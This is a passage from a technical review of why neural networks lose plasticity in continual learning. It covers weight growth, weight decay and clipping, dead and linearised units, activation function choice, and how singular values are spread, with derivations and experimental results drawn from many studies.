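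Normalisation also makes the weights grow. Rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged, so each plain gradient step is perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length $s$ then raises the squared norm by $s^2$. With steps of length 0.1, a norm of 10 would double after 30,000 steps, about the length of a single task in Kumar and colleagues' random-label benchmark. As the weights grow, the effective learning rate falls. This may help on one fixed task, as planned reductions in the learning rate often do, but over a sequence of tasks, each new task begins at a lower effective rate than the last. *SingularClip* (2026) lists this decay as one of three recently characterised mechanisms of plasticity loss, alongside dormant units and conflicting gradients from earlier tasks.

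Weight growth therefore makes the outputs too sensitive to updates in networks without normalisation, and not sensitive enough in networks with it.

### Relabelled images over millions of steps

Lyle and colleagues tested whether weight growth accompanies a loss of plasticity by training several architectures on CIFAR-10 for 15 million steps, repeatedly assigning new random labels. In every architecture, the weight norm rose as plasticity fell. Performance on new tasks declined smoothly as the norm grew in networks with normalisation layers. In networks without these layers, the norm rose quickly and then levelled off.

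The plateau occurred because ReLU units were dying. When a unit dies, its outgoing weights stop changing along with its incoming ones, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero. A network full of dead units therefore has few weights that can still grow, and it may end with a smaller norm than a healthy network that is still learning. Someone comparing only the final norms could conclude that weight growth is harmless.

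Lyle and colleagues argue on these grounds that weight growth can cause plasticity loss even though the final weight norm does not reliably predict it. This is a fair response to correlations that don't fit the view, such as the reversed one that *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports for CIFAR-100 with classes added over time. But if dead units can hide the relation, correlations are weak evidence either way, and changing the norm directly is a better test.

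In their work on normalisation, Lyle and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which they replaced 500 times. The network's gradients grew to unstable values without normalisation layers and shrank sharply with them, and performance fell in both cases. The researchers then rescaled the normalised network's weights to their initial norm after training on each set of labels, without changing the weights' direction. This network kept learning as well as a fresh one through hundreds of relabellings.

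Rescaling doesn't change what such a network computes or the relative sizes of a layer's singular values, and it cannot by itself revive a dead unit. The benefit must therefore have come from larger steps relative to the weights. This is the strongest evidence for the view, but it concerns the ratio of step size to weight size, not small weights as such. Lyle and colleagues illustrated the point by training twin networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, one with growing weights and one with fixed norms. When they lowered the second network's learning rate layer by layer to match the first network's effective rate, the two learned identically.

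### L2 regularisation, weight decay and clipping

The oldest way to limit weight growth is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to $\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so that each step also pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay applies the shrinkage directly:

$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)W_t - \eta u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the optimiser's update and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent. They differ under Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest.

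In a normalised layer, weight decay works by controlling the relative step, which is the size of each update divided by the norm of the weights. It cannot make the function simpler, because the function does not depend on the scale of the weights. Suppose each update has length $U$ before it is multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, and is perpendicular to the weights, whose norm is $R$. The update adds $\eta^2U^2$ to the squared norm, while a decay of $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda R^2$. Once these balance, the relative step $\eta U/R$ equals $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, or about 1.4% for a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) give a fuller derivation that allows for momentum in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, and also find that the relative step depends mainly on the product $\eta\lambda$. The initial norm does not appear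 in the result, so weight decay replaces the scale chosen at initialisation with one determined by the optimiser's settings.

On permuted digits, Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation stopped the weights from growing and reduced but did not eliminate the loss of plasticity. The regularised network had more dead units and a lower effective rank than an unregularised one. Only a narrow range of penalty strengths helped, and others made the loss of plasticity worse. Lyle and colleagues had more success when they combined a small L2 penalty with layer normalisation. They trained networks on 20 altered versions of CIFAR-10 in turn, for 75,000 steps each, and accuracy tended to rise from task to task in all three architectures. In reinforcement learning on Atari video games, however, the penalty interfered with learning.

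A penalty pulls on every weight, including those that are useful for the next task. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) limit the size of the weights without pulling them towards any point. If a layer's initial weights come from the range $-s$ to $s$, the method resets any weight beyond $\pm\kappa s$ to the nearer limit after each update. For a layer with 512 inputs and $s = 1/\sqrt{512}$, setting $\kappa = 2$ keeps the weights between −0.088 and 0.088.

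Elsayed and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other half, which normally gives lower test accuracy than training on all the data at once. Clipping the weights once, between the two stages, removed the difference. The best limit for this clipping was 20 times the initial range, which suggests that the lower accuracy came from a few very large weights rather than from the general size of the weights.

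The researchers then gave a small network a stream of one million examples, one at a time. When they permuted the pixels of MNIST images every 5,000 examples, clipping, L2 Init (a penalty on distance from the initial weights) and several other methods all maintained accuracy, while plain SGD and Adam did not. In two further problems they permuted only the labels, so features learned earlier remained useful. Only the networks with clipped weights kept improving on these problems. This supports their argument that a constant pull towards a fixed point makes a network unlearn useful weights.

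Clipping also helped in reinforcement learning. It prevented a standard algorithm's late collapse in the simulated-robot environments where that collapse occurred. On several Atari games, it greatly improved two agents that made ten times the usual number of updates per step of play. Elsayed and colleagues prove that clipping limits how strongly the output can respond to the input, but the limit is too loose to explain much. For three layers of 512 units with $\kappa = 2$, a change in the input could grow more than 90,000-fold under their formula.

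### Normalize-and-Project and the need for a schedule

Normalize-and-Project (NaP) turns the rescaling experiment into a general training method. Lyle and colleagues place a normalisation layer before every activation function and regularly rescale each layer's weights to their initial norm. In one Atari agent, rescaling every 1,000 steps worked about as well as rescaling at every step. The normalisation layers also have learnable scales and offsets. The user can rescale these too, pull them towards their initial values or, in short runs, leave them alone.

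Across 200 relabellings of random-label data, adding NaP improved almost every other plasticity method the researchers tried and narrowed the differences between them. The exception was ReDo, which resets inactive units. NaP did little harm to accuracy on ordinary data. An image network scored 94.64% on CIFAR-10 with it and 94.65% without, and a language model with 400 million parameters predicted 45.7% of tokens (words or word fragments) correctly with it and 44.8% without. In the hardest test, an agent played ten Atari games in turn and then played all ten again. In the second round, the NaP agent learned about as well as a fresh network, while the standard agent did poorly on every game. The researchers reset the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule at each change of game, so the training procedure relied on knowing when the task changed.

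In the same experiments, weight growth also helped by acting as an unplanned learning-rate schedule. When Lyle and colleagues held the effective learning rate constant, the Atari agent Rainbow often did worse than with unconstrained weights, and in some games it barely improved. Performance recovered when they reduced the learning rate linearly from $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, which roughly matches the decline in effective rate that weight growth usually causes. The need for this decline may also explain why L2 penalties harm such agents, since they keep the effective rate too high for the fine adjustments that some games require.

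A network may therefore need a temporary rise in its effective learning rate at the start of a new task. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They trained networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or all of the data, then raised the learning rate again and trained for another 70 epochs on the full set. When the weight norms were held fixed, final test accuracy was the same however much data the first phase had used. When the weights were unconstrained, updates in the second phase were of similar size, but the networks' internal features changed less and the networks generalised worse. This is evidence that the effective learning rate matters for generalisation as well as trainability.

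### The objection that fixed norms slow learning

In their study of the causes of plasticity loss, Lyle and colleagues found that rescaling each layer's weights to their initial norm slowed optimisation, whereas normalising the layer's features did not. A likely reason is that, without normalisation, the norm of the weights limits how large the outputs can become, and a classifier needs large outputs to make confident predictions.

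In a normalised network this restriction largely disappears. Wen and colleagues consider a weight matrix $W$ that follows a normalisation layer with a learnable scale $\gamma$. Replacing $W$ by $cW$ and $\gamma$ by $\gamma/c$ leaves the function unchanged, so $\gamma$ can compensate for the fixed norm of $W$. Their method, Hyperball, keeps each weight matrix at its initial norm and fixes the length of each update, so the learning rate directly sets the size of the update relative to the weights. They applied it to Muon, a recent optimiser, in language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The standard AdamW optimiser (Adam with weight decay) would have needed 20–30% more data to reach the same loss as Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay.

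Other normalised designs provide similar evidence, although they change more than the weights. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that normalises its weight vectors and internal signals, and reaches the same accuracy as a standard one in 4 to 20 times fewer steps, without weight decay. In reinforcement learning, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that returns its weights to unit norm after every update. The agent averaged a normalised score of 0.848 across 57 control tasks, compared with 0.818 for the version of its predecessor that used the most compute, and needed neither weight decay nor periodic resets. It also used a different loss and rescaled its rewards, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the fixed norms alone.

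These results show that fixed norms need not slow training, but networks that combine them with normalisation can still fail. Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of the possible pairs. With fixed norms, it generalised quickly to the remaining pairs without layer normalisation, but not at all with it. Layer normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which saturated the softmax, and the fixed norms prevented the network from shrinking its attention weights to compensate. Applying weight decay to the learnable scales of the normalisation layers solved the problem.

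### Weight decay in language models

A weight decay of 0.1, commonly used for language models, does not prevent plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on repeated cycles of eight languages and measured how efficiently copies of them learned Vietnamese. With a decay of 0.1, models of every size from 5 million to 314 million parameters eventually learned it less efficiently. The average size of the weights tended to rise, but it tracked the decline poorly. In a model with 106 million parameters, the weights shrank steadily from the eighth to the twentieth cycle, after learning had begun to deteriorate. Learning improved during the first seven cycles in a model with 53 million parameters, even though its weights were growing.

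Stronger weight decay appears to make language models more adaptable. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. For six reasoning tasks, the best pretraining decay was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. In the second case, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the pretraining loss, from 2.6088 to 2.6208, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

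Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting, made information in the model's internal signals easier to extract with a linear classifier, and lowered the rank of the attention matrices, roughly halving it in one type of matrix at a decay of 1.0. They do not attribute the gain in plasticity to smaller weights. They measured plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, which also reflects how useful the pretrained features already were, and they did not compare the model with a fresh network. The results are a good reason to use more weight decay in pretraining, but they do not show whether it helps by preserving anything that fresh weights had.

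## The view that active and varied units keep a network plastic

Rescaling the weights cannot revive a dead ReLU unit, because each preactivation stays on the same side of zero. Some researchers therefore look for the source of plasticity in the units. In a newly initialised network, nearly every unit passes gradients for some inputs, and different units respond to different inputs. Long training can destroy both properties, and gradient descent often has no direct way to restore them.

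### How random weights make units active and varied

The symmetry used to derive Kaiming initialisation also keeps units active. A new ReLU unit's preactivation is as likely to be positive as negative, so on average a unit is active on half of its inputs.

Units differ in the share of inputs on which they are active. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of a unit's preactivation over the data. If the preactivations are roughly Gaussian, the unit is active on a share $\Phi(m/s)$ of the inputs, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. The share is 50% when $m = 0$, 16% when $m = -s$, 2.3% when $m = -2s$ and 0.13% when $m = -3s$. In a set of 1,200 images, 0.13% is one or two images, so training need not move the mean far to make a unit inactive on nearly every input.

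Because the random weights are also independent, each unit responds to a different set of inputs. This variety shrinks with depth in a plain ReLU network because each layer makes inputs more alike. After ten layers, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.87, and a unit responds to exactly one of them only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for uncorrelated inputs.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent cannot create variety among identical units. Their theorem extends the argument for random initial weights from pairs of identical units to whole groups, showing that units with the same outputs and error signals remain copies of one another. A layer of 100 units in ten such groups has no more degrees of freedom than a layer of ten units. The proof also covers units whose weights stay fixed because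 their activation function has zero slope on every input.

To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, built a wider one from copies of its units and trained both further. Under SGD and Adam, the copies stayed identical. In fully connected networks, adding noise 1% the size of the gradient to a single gradient step was enough to start separating them, and dropout also worked. Units are therefore fully trapped only if they are exact copies, though units that are merely similar also receive similar gradients and may separate slowly.

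### Dead, dormant and linearised units

Some units still respond but contribute very little. To count these as well as dead units, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each unit in a layer of $H$ units the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

which is its average absolute output relative to the average for the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a unit is dormant if its average output is at most a tenth of the layer's average. With $\tau = 0$, only units that always output zero count.

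Sokar and colleagues found few dormant units in Atari agents at the start of training and steadily more as training continued. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant units fell while the labels stayed the same but jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them. Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect an agent's performance.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Atari agent Rainbow on a repeating sequence of games, with 20 million frames per visit. Eventually, less than 1% of the units in the last hidden layers produced a non-zero output. On the tenth visit to Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, even though the loss was large. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights changed 75% as much.

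A unit can also fail while remaining active. If a ReLU unit's preactivation is positive for every input, its output equals its preactivation. Gradients pass through this linearised unit at full strength, but it adds no nonlinearity to the function the network computes. If all the hidden units between two layers of weights are linearised, the two layers reduce to one, since $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$. A unit with a smooth activation function is also effectively linear if its preactivations vary so little that they cover only a nearly straight part of the curve.

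Lyle and colleagues' 2024 study of the causes of plasticity loss derives a limit on what a fully linearised network can learn in one step. It uses the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how a small gradient step changes the network's outputs. The NTK is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the output on different inputs. If the network has a single output and no biases, each gradient is a linear function of the input, $\nabla_\theta f(x) = Ax$. The NTK is then $X^\top A^\top A X$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs, so its rank cannot exceed the number of input dimensions. For 1,200 MNIST images of 784 pixels, one small step can therefore change the 1,200 outputs in at most 784 independent directions, which seriously restricts a network that has to memorise random labels. Dead units can reduce the rank further.

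Linearity does not by itself stop a network from learning new tasks. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, repeatedly gave new random labels to a small set of MNIST images that a linear classifier could separate. Networks of 1 to 16 layers without activation functions kept learning. ReLU networks of every depth learned faster at first but eventually did worse than linear networks of the same depth. The researchers point out that a linear unit is positive on some inputs and negative on others, whereas a linearised ReLU unit is positive on nearly all of them. They measure the difference by unit sign entropy,

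$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the unit's output is positive. The entropy is 1 when $p$ is one half and only 0.08 when $p$ is 1% or 99%, so a low value can indicate either a nearly dead unit or a linearised one.

### The moments after a task change

Lyle and colleagues trained a small network until it had memorised random MNIST labels, then reshuffled the labels and continued training from the same weights and optimiser state. Training on the new labels began with an erasing phase, in which the network's confidence in its old predictions, most of which were now wrong, fell quickly. A disentanglement phase followed, in which the network fitted the new labels. The number of dead units rose sharply during the erasing phase, when many first-layer units received updates that raised or lowered their preactivations for every training image at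 once. Gradients later became more varied, and some of the dead units recovered.

A ReLU unit can die within a few steps of a switch to a new task. Becoming less confident quickly lowers the network's loss, and either smaller output weights or smaller outputs from the hidden units can make it less confident. In practice, the hidden outputs shrink. Only positive preactivations contribute to these outputs, so the gradient pushes those preactivations down. Adam then makes the steps too large, because its estimate of gradient size dates from the end of the previous task, when gradients were tiny. Resetting Adam's state at the switch cut the number of units that died by about half.

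Nakatsuka and Kubo explain why this downward push returns with every task. By the end of a task, a unit's outgoing weights favour the labels of the images on which it is active. After the switch, these predictions are confidently wrong, so lowering the unit's output on those images reduces the loss. In a simplified model with one hidden layer, the average push is proportional to

$$\sum_n K_n\,\phi'(z_n)\,\phi(z_n), \qquad K_n = \mu^\top x_n + 1,$$

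where $z_n$ is the unit's preactivation for image $x_n$, $\mu$ is the mean image, and a positive sum lowers the mean preactivation. For ReLU, $\phi'(z)\phi(z)$ is never negative. If pixel values are not negative either, every $K_n$ is at least one, so no image pushes the mean back up. The same property makes the images move together. A gradient step on one image changes the unit's weights along that image, which shifts the preactivation in the same direction for every other image that shares bright pixels with it.

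In MNIST networks with five activation functions, 82–100% of live units shifted down in the first 200 updates after a switch. Except with leaky ReLU, the formula gave the right direction for 90–100% of units but accounted for only 13–60% of the gradient's size.

Nakatsuka and Kubo then tested whether flatter slopes cause slower learning. They took a network at one point in training and gave it the activation slopes from another point, without changing its outputs at that moment. In three experiments with fully connected networks, restoring early slopes to a degraded network raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points, and giving late slopes to an early network lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. On Continual ImageNet, early slopes recovered about 55% of the lost accuracy. These results are the best causal evidence that a network needs units that pass gradients. The result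 was less clear on permuted digits, where late slopes lowered accuracy by 12.5 points but restoring early ones also lowered it, by 3.4.

The number of dead units is a poorer guide to plasticity. On Continual ImageNet, a network with a lower learning rate lost no plasticity, although 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead. On permuted digits, limiting the norm of each unit's weights prevented loss of plasticity, yet 91.3% of first-layer units had died by the 500th task. Networks can evidently learn these tasks with a small share of their units.

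### What layer normalisation restores

Without learned scales and offsets, layer normalisation keeps the preactivations for each input at mean 0 and variance 1 throughout training, close to the distribution that common initialisation schemes aim for. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation sped up learning on individual tasks and helped networks learn later ones. Most of the benefit came from dividing by the standard deviation rather than subtracting the mean. Shifting the normalised preactivations by one before a ReLU often did no harm, so keeping the distribution stable may matter more than centring it exactly on zero.

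Layer normalisation can also revive dead units, as Lyle and colleagues show in their work on effective learning rates. Consider a simpler version that divides the preactivation vector $z$ by its length. The output of an active unit $j$ then depends on the preactivation of a dead unit $i$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{z_j}{\|z\|}\right) = -\phi'\!\left(\frac{z_j}{\|z\|}\right)\frac{z_i z_j}{\|z\|^3}.$$

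This derivative is small but not zero, and Adam may enlarge the resulting steps enough to reactivate the dead unit. The effect requires normalisation before the activation function, because the unit still receives no gradient if normalisation comes afterwards.

However, layer normalisation fixes the mean across units for each input, not the mean across inputs for each unit. Suppose that half of a layer's preactivations stay close to 1 for every input and the other half stay close to −1. The layer's preactivations then have the required mean and variance for every input, but with ReLU, half of the units are dead and the rest are linearised.

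The results of Nakatsuka and Kubo partly fit this explanation. On Continual ImageNet, a network with layer normalisation ended up 17.8 points behind one trained from scratch. Subtracting the average over the data from each layer's inputs reduced the gap to 1.3 points, but the same change left a gap of 8.8 points on permuted digits. Batch normalisation controls each unit's mean and variance across a batch, yet networks with it still fell behind by 11.0 points on Continual ImageNet and 9.3 on permuted digits. Fixing batch normalisation's learned offsets at zero widened both gaps, so a shift in preactivations cannot fully explain these losses.

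Layer normalisation also does not stop weight growth from lowering the effective learning rate, which is one reason to combine it with weight decay.

### Activation functions that keep passing gradients

An early attempt to prevent inactive units was concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which turns each preactivation into two outputs:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(z) = [\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)].$$

CReLU outputs both $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$, so one of the two is positive unless $z$ is exactly zero. When Abbas and colleagues used CReLU in Rainbow, about half of the outputs remained non-zero. Over repeated visits to five Atari games, the agent matched or exceeded the level that a fresh ReLU agent reached on its first visit, and a version with fewer parameters also kept its plasticity. CReLU and ReLU did about equally well when agents learned a single game from scratch, so CReLU's advantage seems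 to come from handling change. The CReLU agent still forgot each game between visits. Lewandowski and colleagues note that CReLU does not prevent low sign entropy, because $z$ can still be positive for every input, which makes one output linear and leaves the other dead.

In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lute Lillo and Nick Cheney tested eleven activation functions in the same small convolutional network. Nine of them reached between 71% and 74% accuracy when the network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, but accuracy with those nine ranged from 20.9% to 33.0% when the classes arrived in stages. Forgetting also lowers accuracy in the staged setting, so plasticity may explain only part of the spread.

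The results depended heavily on how the functions treated negative preactivations. Leaky ReLU multiplies them by a constant slope, often 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. Lillo and Cheney found that slopes between 0.6 and 0.9, which make the function nearly linear, worked best. Accuracy was lower as the slope approached zero, where about 45% of units became inactive, and also as it approached one, even though few units were inactive there.

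The researchers also multiplied all preactivations by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch in every ten, then measured how many units still had almost no slope afterwards. Networks with tanh or the similar sigmoid function failed to recover in 49.8% of runs, compared with 13.3% for the leaky functions. Networks tended to fail more often when their activation function had a slope below 0.001 over more of the range from −100 to 100 (correlation 0.84). The slope is that small over about 96% of the range for tanh, 50% for ReLU and none of it for leaky ReLU.

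Lillo and Cheney used these results to design Smooth-Leaky, which replaces the sharp corner of leaky ReLU with a curve:

$$f(x) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x\,\sigma(cx/p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ is the slope for very negative inputs, and $c$ and $p$ set the width of the curve. A randomised version draws $\alpha$ from a range during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over a whole sequence of tasks. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU whose slope approaches zero for very negative inputs, and 5+1 CIFAR alternates between tasks with five classes and tasks with one.

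| Activation function | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR | 5+1 CIFAR | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.9 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 4.8 | 73.7 |
| Tanh | 70.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 28.6 | 71.0 |
| Swish | 83.4 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 35.3 | 82.6 |
| CReLU | 82.7 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 20.6 | 84.9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 84.1 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 48.9 | 85.3 |
| Randomised Smooth-Leaky | 84.3 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 57.0 | 86.2 |

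Most of the improvement over ReLU comes from the negative slope, since a well-tuned leaky ReLU nearly matches the new function on four of the five benchmarks. The scores do not compare each network with a newly initialised one, so they reflect both plasticity and how fast a network with a given activation function learns initially. In reinforcement learning on a cycle of four simulated robots, the randomised function again had the highest average score, 0.39. Sigmoid came second with 0.33, although it and tanh had done worst in the recovery tests.

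### The objection that units which cannot die also lose plasticity

Dead units are not the whole problem, because networks can lose plasticity even when their activation function always has some slope. Lyle and colleagues saw this with leaky ReLU, at a slope of 0.01, when they abruptly replaced all the labels. The same happened with GeLU, a smooth function much like Swish. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) describes a similar decline with tanh on random-label MNIST, and reports that adding a learned linear part to each unit's activation function helped.

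Lyle and colleagues reply that dead units are only one result of a broader problem, in which preactivations shift away from their initial distribution. This shift kills a ReLU unit, moves a tanh or Swish unit to a nearly flat part of its curve, and linearises a leaky ReLU unit by putting almost all its inputs on one side of zero. In convolutional networks, they saw the number of linearised units rise just after a task change, across several activation functions.

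The formula from Nakatsuka and Kubo shows how far a leaky unit's mean preactivation may fall. With a slope of 0.1, negative preactivations push the mean up only a hundredth as strongly as positive ones of the same size push it down. If preactivations are Gaussian and all images have equal weight, the two effects balance when only about 4% of preactivations are positive. With a slope of 0.7, they balance at about 39%, which may help explain why Lillo and Cheney found steep negative slopes so effective.

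Controlling the preactivations can also help a network whose units never die completely. ELU, for example, flattens out for negative preactivations but keeps a small slope. On random-label CIFAR-10, an ordinary ELU network fell to chance accuracy. Nakatsuka and Kubo capped the norm of each unit's incoming weights at its value after the first task, which kept the preactivations from spreading into the flat region. The network then averaged 86.0% accuracy over tasks 31 to 50.

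A network can have active units with varied signs and still lose trainability. Lewandowski and colleagues found this in networks with a sine activation function, which had high sign entropy. They had more success with deep Fourier features, which feed each preactivation into both a sine and a cosine, so that one of the two is always close to a straight line with a useful slope. Networks with these features memorised new random labels on 100 successive tasks.

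Keeping preactivations near their initial distribution can also hurt performance when the labels are real. Nakatsuka and Kubo centred the inputs to each layer of a ReLU network and restrained its biases, a combination that had preserved 99% accuracy through 200 random-label tasks. On 5+1 CIFAR, the network with these changes scored 6 to 12 points below an unmodified one on every five-class task from task 3 to task 29.

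## The view that evenly spread singular values keep a network plastic

A layer can lose most of its usefulness while every unit in it stays active. Suppose a layer has 512-dimensional input and 512 units, all with nearly the same incoming weights. Each unit may respond to half of the examples, but the layer responds strongly to one input direction and hardly at all to the other 511. Some researchers therefore argue that newly initialised weights are plastic because they act on nearly all directions with similar strength, and that training makes them act strongly on only a few.

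Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions and the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, all of length one. The layer turns $v_i$ into $u_i$ scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and backpropagation scales an error signal along $u_i$ by the same factor. The condition number $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ compares the most strongly scaled direction with the least.

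Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, give a small example of the harm. A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output has the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = (0, a).$$

Its first task is to output 0 for the input $(1,0)$, which it already does for any $a$. Its next task is to output 1 for the input $(0,1)$. This signal passes through two weights of size $a$, so the output is $a^2$. The gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the other, so if $a$ is small, both learn slowly. A gradient step on the squared error changes each from $a$ to $a(1 + \eta(1-a^2))$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and $a = 0.01$, which gives $W_1$ a condition number of 100, the weights take about 43 steps to reach one half. With $a = 0.0001$ and a condition number of 10,000,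 they take about 91.

Small weights grow by a nearly constant percentage per step here, so the number of steps rises only with the logarithm of the condition number. There is still a delay, but it is much smaller than Lewandowski and colleagues estimate, because they assume that the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number itself.

### Effective rank

The condition number depends on only two singular values. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts all the nonzero ones, but it treats a singular value of 0.0001 like one of 10. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension of rank that takes relative size into account. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_i$, then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

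$$\mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) has an effective rank of 4. With singular values (10, 1, 1, 1), the effective rank is about 2.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4. A related measure, stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It falls further when one singular value dominates, from 4 to 1.03 for the same two matrices.

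Orthogonal initialisation makes all of a layer's singular values equal. With independent Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, the singular values of a large $n \times n$ layer range from almost 0 to about 2. The effective rank is high, about $0.8n$, but the condition number is large. Networks with Gaussian weights usually learn well, so plasticity cannot depend on the size of each layer's smallest singular value. A more defensible claim is that most of the singular values must be appreciably above zero.

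The rank of a layer's weights can differ from the rank of its features, the outputs it produces on a set of data. Dohare and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features and saw it fall on permuted digits. If the inputs are brighter and darker copies of one image, a layer without biases produces features of rank one, even if its weights are orthogonal. Conversely, a layer with a single input $x$ whose units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - b_i)$ with different thresholds $b_i$ has a weight matrix of rank one, but its features can have as many independent directions as there are units.

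Lewandowski and colleagues prefer to control the weights because a penalty on features protects a property only for the current data, which may change with the next task. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* instead describes a method that keeps the effective rank of the features high and adds an L2 penalty on the weights.

### How training concentrates the weights

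In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand tracked the singular values of a convolutional network on random-label CIFAR-10. The condition number of every layer except the last grew roughly exponentially. In the first layer, the largest singular value only about tripled, because weight decay restrained it, while more and more of the other singular values became small.

They attribute this to the low dimension of the gradients. Updates during a task mostly lie in a small subspace, so the weights build up along a few directions. An error signal $g = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$ reaches the previous layer as

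$$W^\top g = \sum_i \sigma_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

While the task stays the same, the error signals lie mostly along the strong directions and pass through at full strength. A new task may produce errors along weak directions. If the singular values there are a hundredth of the largest, the signal that reaches the earlier layers is a hundred times weaker than it would be along the strongest direction. The concentration of singular values can therefore slow learning on a new task without having noticeably slowed it on the previous one.

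The researchers also proved a lower bound on this delay for a two-layer linear network trained with the norms of both weight matrices held constant. If the new task needs exactly the weakest directions of both layers, the training time is at least of order $\log(m\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the smaller of the two condition numbers and $m$ measures how much weight the task needs in those directions. Weight growth cannot cause this delay, because the norms are fixed. The bound is logarithmic, like the delay in the two-unit example, so a condition number has to become very large before this mechanism alone slows learning by a large factor.

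Experiments that lower the rank of the initial weights have given mixed results. In a small MNIST network, learning slowed steadily as the rank fell, but Chung and colleagues' robot-control agents did best at an intermediate rank.

### The argument from the neural tangent kernel

Rosseau and colleagues offer a more general reason to keep singular values even, based on the empirical neural tangent kernel. Take a network's outputs on the examples of a task as one long vector $f$, and let $J$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights. The kernel is $K = JJ^\top$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, a small step of gradient descent changes the outputs and the loss by about

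$$\Delta f = -\eta K g, \qquad \Delta L = -\eta\, g^\top K g.$$

Progress on a task therefore depends on how strongly $K$ acts along $g$, the direction in which the outputs need to move. If $Kg = 0$, gradient descent makes no progress.

Before a new task arrives, nobody knows which direction the network will have to learn. Scaling up the kernel $K$ does not help, because the learning rate must be smaller to keep training stable. With a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, progress in the slowest direction is proportional to $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $K$. This ratio is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which makes $K$ a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. A learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the strong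 direction in one step, but only 1% of the error in the weak direction. Halving the error in the weak direction takes 69 steps.

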